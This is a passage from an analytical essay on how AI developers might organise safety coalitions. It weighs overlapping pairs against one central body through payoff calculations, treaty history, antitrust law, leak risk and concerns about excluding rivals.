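| Warnings of attacks and jailbreaks | Mostly | To the recipients | Within days or weeks |
| Mutual testing of models | Partly, as models differ | To the partners | Within weeks |
| Reports of incidents and near misses | Only with common definitions | Only if companies report honestly | Within months |
| Alignment research | Rarely | When published | After years, if at all |
| Safeguards against catastrophe | No | Seldom | Perhaps never |

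Warnings meet all three conditions best, but developers hardly need overlapping coalitions to learn what warnings are worth. A company that receives a warning can try the attack on its own model, fix the weakness and count how many attempts the fix blocks. It could do this in a single inclusive coalition, and if recipients reported their counts to the sender, everyone would know what the warning had achieved. Overlap would also reveal little about the value of warnings, because they spread so easily between coalitions.

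Mutual testing is a better case for overlapping coalitions, because most of the benefit stays with the two developers involved. If OpenAI tested models with both Anthropic and Google, it could compare how many serious flaws each partner found and how much work OpenAI had done for that partner in return. The comparison would be imperfect because some partners are better at testing than others.

Near misses might also work if several groups defined incidents the same way. Otherwise, the group that reported most honestly would look the most dangerous, and a developer that imitated the groups that looked safer would learn to report less.

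The results of alignment research and safeguards against catastrophe come too late or too rarely for any comparison to help. Developers would still have to judge this work by its reasoning and by experiments on current models, and they would have to pay for it partly for reasons other than profit.

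## What does having several coalitions cost?

Of the arrangements calculated earlier, pairs give imitating developers the clearest view of the return on safety work, but they also need the most agreements. Six developers need 15 agreements, and each has five memberships instead of one. Ten developers need 45 agreements, and each has nine memberships. Every membership takes meetings, legal review and staff time. The 2020 model doesn't show how this work adds up because it averages payoffs over coalitions.

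### When do running costs cancel the gain?

In the earlier example, a unit of safety work costs 1 and has a private marginal return of 1.5, of which an imitating developer in a pair sees 1.2. Contributing therefore looks better than free-riding by 0.2 per pair. Suppose each membership also has a fixed cost *k* that only contributors bear, for example because lawyers have to check whatever a developer sends. Over five pairs, the visible gain from contributing is

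$$5\,(1.2-1-k) = 1-5k$$

which disappears when *k* reaches 0.2. Administration can cost at most a fifth as much as the safety work itself. The table shows the same limit for other returns, and for trios in which every two developers meet equally often, which also take five memberships each.

| Private marginal return | Highest fixed cost per membership in pairs | In trios |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0 | contributing never looks better |
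| 1.5 | 0.20 | contributing never looks better |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 0.80 |

These limits are for a developer that does a full unit of work for every coalition. If it has only one unit to divide among five partners, the visible gain per pair falls to 0.04, but the amount of paperwork stays the same. Fixed overhead therefore burdens small developers most.

In the 2020 model, the running cost applies to free-riders as well as contributors, so it doesn't affect which of them does better. It can still make both do worse than a developer that stays out. If outsiders receive nothing and a share *x* of members contribute, the average member earns 2*x* − *k* per pair, where *k* is the running cost. The published simulations use *k* = 1, so the average member does better than an outsider only when more than half of the members contribute.

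Developers can save money by forming fewer pairs. If the six arrange themselves in a ring, where each cooperates only with its two neighbours, they need six agreements instead of fifteen. A lone contributor still does better than the average free-rider by 0.2, but it can see this only if it sees the results of all its rivals. If it sees only its two partners' results, it finds itself 0.25 behind them. With all fifteen pairs, every rival is a partner, so comparing results with partners is more reliable.

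Developers that already know the payoffs do worse in pairs than in one inclusive agreement. If each developer does one unit of work, each earns 8 − *k* in the inclusive agreement and 2 − 5*k* if they divide the work among five pairs. If the work is a warning that a developer can send to all five partners, each earns 8 − 5*k* in pairs, which is the same benefit as in the inclusive agreement but with four extra sets of running costs.

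### The case for one body

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew on the history of trade, environmental and other treaties and found that a central body saves money and makes it easier to take part. Hundreds of environmental agreements require countries to send delegates to separate meetings and report to separate secretariats, a burden that falls hardest on poor countries. In AI, each new organisation also has to hire from the same small pool of technical experts.

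A central body is also more powerful. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). No AI agreement has comparable authority.

But large bodies take a long time to create. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expect AI negotiations to be slow because some countries have much more at stake and know much more than others. Six companies can move faster than 125 governments. They signed the White House accord 17 days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, although the accord requires little of them.

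If a central body fails, everything that depends on it fails too, and if it survives without achieving anything, it can block better efforts. Lobbyists also need to win over only one organisation. With several coalitions, however, powerful companies can afford to send people to every meeting, and smaller ones can't. Under either structure, an industry body begins under the control of the companies it is meant to check.

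Cihon and colleagues thought a well-designed central body could be better than fragmentation and a badly designed one worse, and they proposed monitoring whether the existing organisations began to coordinate on their own. Six years later, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by Maas, still describes the international response as fragmented, unevenly representative and overwhelmingly non-binding. It also criticises Maas for often writing about what "we" should do, which hides the differences between states, international institutions and companies. Any advice on coalition structure has the same problem, since a design that suits the leading developers may not suit anyone else.

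### Joining the weakest agreement

When several agreements exist, a developer can join the one that has the weakest requirements and claim credit for joining. Political scientists call this forum shopping. Vasconcelos and colleagues explicitly leave it out of their model.

Suppose a strict agreement requires one unit of safety work, which costs a developer 1 and returns 0.5, and signing it costs another 0.1 in lawyers' time. A developer that keeps its promises will sign if the goodwill it earns is worth more than 0.6. Now suppose a second agreement requires nothing, costs the same to sign and earns goodwill worth 0.3. Signing that one leaves the developer 0.2 better off, so it will sign the strict agreement only if the goodwill from it is worth more than 0.8. Developers for which that goodwill is worth between 0.6 and 0.8 will sign the weak agreement instead.

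Governments have engaged in forum shopping for decades. Cihon and colleagues describe how rich countries resisted attempts to deal with intellectual property at the UN's trade and development body, and moved it first to another UN agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. The United States led most of the successful cases, which suggests that forum shopping mainly helps the strong.

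Having more than one forum can also help less powerful groups. When talks on landmines stalled in one forum, campaigners moved to another and got a treaty banning the mines. A weak agreement may also bring in parties that would otherwise sign nothing. Some scholars credit a US-led partnership on clean development with getting voluntary climate commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

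Having several coalitions does less damage if outsiders can tell a strict agreement from a weak one, as buyers of certified wood learned to do. Laws can also limit the damage by setting minimum requirements, as the EU's AI Act does for companies that decline to sign its voluntary code.

### Conflicting rules, repeated tests and nobody in charge

From 1987, the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, so one environmental treaty was undermining the aims of another. Governments took almost thirty years to agree on an amendment to fix this. AI agreements could conflict similarly if one required members to report incidents publicly and promptly while another required them to keep incidents confidential until everyone had a fix.

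Repeated testing is less clearly a waste. If two tests each miss a dangerous fault 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both miss it only 4% of the time. The benefit shrinks if the tests are similar. Vasconcelos and colleagues say the balance between redundancy and efficiency still needs study.

Responsibility is harder to divide among several coalitions. Suppose a single body would pass an urgent warning to the government 90% of the time. If three coalitions receive the warning and each expects another to pass it on, each might pass it on only half the time. The chance that nobody does is then 12.5%, compared with 10% for the single body. Coalitions could avoid this by agreeing in advance which of them reports each kind of incident.

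New bodies can also become a substitute for action. 李 reports that, in the view of someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation.

### What does American antitrust law allow?

US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps it. An exchange of jailbreak warnings would probably pass that test. According to Lawfare, a coordinated pause is much riskier because it would be illegal per se if a court considered it a limit on output.

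A safety motive may not protect an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling arguably prevents courts and agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines for companies working with competitors in late 2024. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to a submission from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. In mid-November, the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance.

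Antitrust uncertainty already limits what AI developers share about safety. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes the Frontier Model Forum's director, Chris Meserole, who testified that members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify model copying, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Anthropic has been less cautious on its own, and said in February that it was sharing signs of copying with other developers. Engineers often need to act within hours, but antitrust agencies can take months to give an opinion on a proposed collaboration. Start-ups have fewer lawyers and don't belong to the Forum.

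*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a proposed class action brought in September by people who pay for the companies' chatbots. The plaintiffs say the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. Their main evidence is that the other companies' leaders publicly supported Amodei's proposal on the day he made it. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. If a court accepted their argument, even a public offer to slow down if others did could be legally risky, and developers without an agreement would need such offers to signal that they are willing to cooperate.

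Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start working on safety standards. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than one would think from the debate (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

The US government has clarified antitrust rules before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats, and in 2015 Congress wrote that protection into law. A similar statement would probably be enough for most exchanges of AI warnings. It would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, so a pacing agreement would need more than a statement.

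In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced a bill that would protect both information sharing and coordinated delays when they address specified security risks, such as AI that helps build biological weapons. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks, and notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. Just Security's contributors, who helped develop the proposal, think these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. Most of the Chamber's experts preferred guidance to an exemption, partly because guidance is easier to change. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

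### Does a small group raise less concern than a large one?

The withdrawn guidelines contained a safe harbour for collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. ICLE, a research centre that studies law and economics, wants the agencies to restore it and to allow 25% for joint research. Splitting the leading developers into several small coalitions wouldn't bring them under these limits. If six equal developers had the whole market, each would have about 17%, so even a pair would exceed both limits. Three leaders with 25% each would together have 75%.

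European law has a similar limit, 25%, for joint research between competitors. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard-setting agreement normally raises no concern if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and outsiders can use the standard on fair terms. An open body could meet these conditions more easily than a closed group of leaders. A binding agreement on pacing would face legal trouble in either kind of body, because the EU treaty expressly covers agreements that limit technical development.

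In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although they had the technology to do so. AI developers could also turn a common standard into a ceiling if they agreed on a set of safeguards and then avoided exceeding it so as not to embarrass one another.

### Who else learns the secret?

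Some safety information is dangerous, such as a method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon. Theft or carelessness can expose it at any developer that holds it or in any channel it passes through. The table assumes that each developer has a 2% chance of leaking it within a year, that each channel has a 1% chance, and that these risks are independent.

| How a developer shares the finding | Developers that hold it | Channels | Chance of a leak |
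|---|---|---|---|
| With one partner | 2 | 1 | 4.9% |
| Through one agreement of six | 6 | 1 | 12.3% |
| With five partners separately | 6 | 5 | 15.8% |
| Through all fifteen pairs | 6 | 15 | 23.8% |

Several coalitions are therefore safer than one if each keeps its own secrets, but more dangerous if members pass everything on. The earlier calculations led to the same condition for a different reason: developers learn from overlap only when a contribution benefits only the coalition it was made for. One well-protected channel is better for warnings that everyone needs.

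Developers can also share less information. To help detect model copying, a company could send its rivals hashes of suspicious prompts, short codes that let them recognise an identical prompt without receiving its text. The bill in Congress would require companies to limit other uses of the information they receive. This matters because competitors can also learn what a model can do from a report of its dangerous abilities.

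### Does a leaders' coalition shut out its rivals?

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers, though he was giving a personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* attributes a similar view to the administration as a whole. From the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they propose a way to hold safety talks.

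A standard can exclude rivals even if it applies equally to everyone. If outside testing costs $10 million a year, a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion spends 0.1% of it on testing, while a start-up with $50 million spends 20%. Open-weight developers could not meet a rule that required companies to monitor every user or withdraw a faulty model, however much they spent. Such a rule might be justified on safety grounds, but it would also remove the leaders' cheapest competitors.

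A voluntary coalition can't keep a company out of the market by itself. It gains that power when governments, insurers or large customers start to require its certificate, and the planned Standards Authority could gain it too if it succeeds. Rejection by a single body that everyone relied on would be even more dangerous to a company, because with several coalitions it could turn to another. The concern about exclusion is therefore as much about who writes the rules as about how many coalitions there are. Fees in proportion to revenue, published standards, votes for smaller and open-weight developers, and a right of appeal to someone outside the industry would address much of it.

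### One reporting standard with several coalitions under it

Much of the cost of an agreement comes from work that developers could do once for all their agreements, such as defining an incident, writing confidentiality rules and getting legal advice. Suppose this work accounts for 0.15 of the fixed cost of 0.2 per membership. If all six developers adopt a common standard, each has a cost of 0.15 once and 0.05 for each of its five pairs, a total of 0.40 instead of 1. The running costs had cancelled the visible gain of 1, but now 0.6 of it remains.

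A common standard would also make the coalitions more informative, because it could require every group to count near misses the same way and to publish how much each member contributed. Testing and research would stay in the smaller groups. The standard needs to include every developer, but it requires little of them, so reluctant developers have less reason to refuse.

Other designs divide the work by subject. Cihon and colleagues suggest modular agreements that countries can join one at a time, so a country that rejects limits on autonomous weapons might still accept common tests for them. Developers could likewise agree to exchange warnings without agreeing to anything on pacing.

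Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer pause work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would be told, so that they could pause work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. Lawfare notes that the antitrust risk depends on how firmly developers commit to the scheme. The risk is therefore lowest under the weakest form of the scheme, in which each company decides for itself whether to pause.

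### Starting small and merging later

Vasconcelos and colleagues give carbon trading as an example of small coalitions that may eventually merge, since local, national and regional markets could gradually join into a more efficient global one. The WTO similarly grew, over decades, out of an earlier general agreement and many regional and sectoral treaties. AI developers may not have that much time.

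Developers that have learned the return on safety work would gain a lot by merging into one coalition, but they need to keep that knowledge. They can no longer observe the return in a single coalition, so newcomers that never worked in pairs may conclude that they are better off free-riding. Members could guard against this by publishing what the pairs achieved before they merge, and by keeping a few pairs to test one another's models.

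Small coalitions may also refuse to merge because their members want to keep their advantage over outsiders. An expiry date would help, since members would have to decide whether to renew the agreement, open it to others or let it end. Cihon and colleagues recommend expiry clauses and periodic renegotiation because early choices tend to last. For example, the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol borrowed targets and timetables from the Montreal Protocol, although Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that climate change was a different strategic problem.
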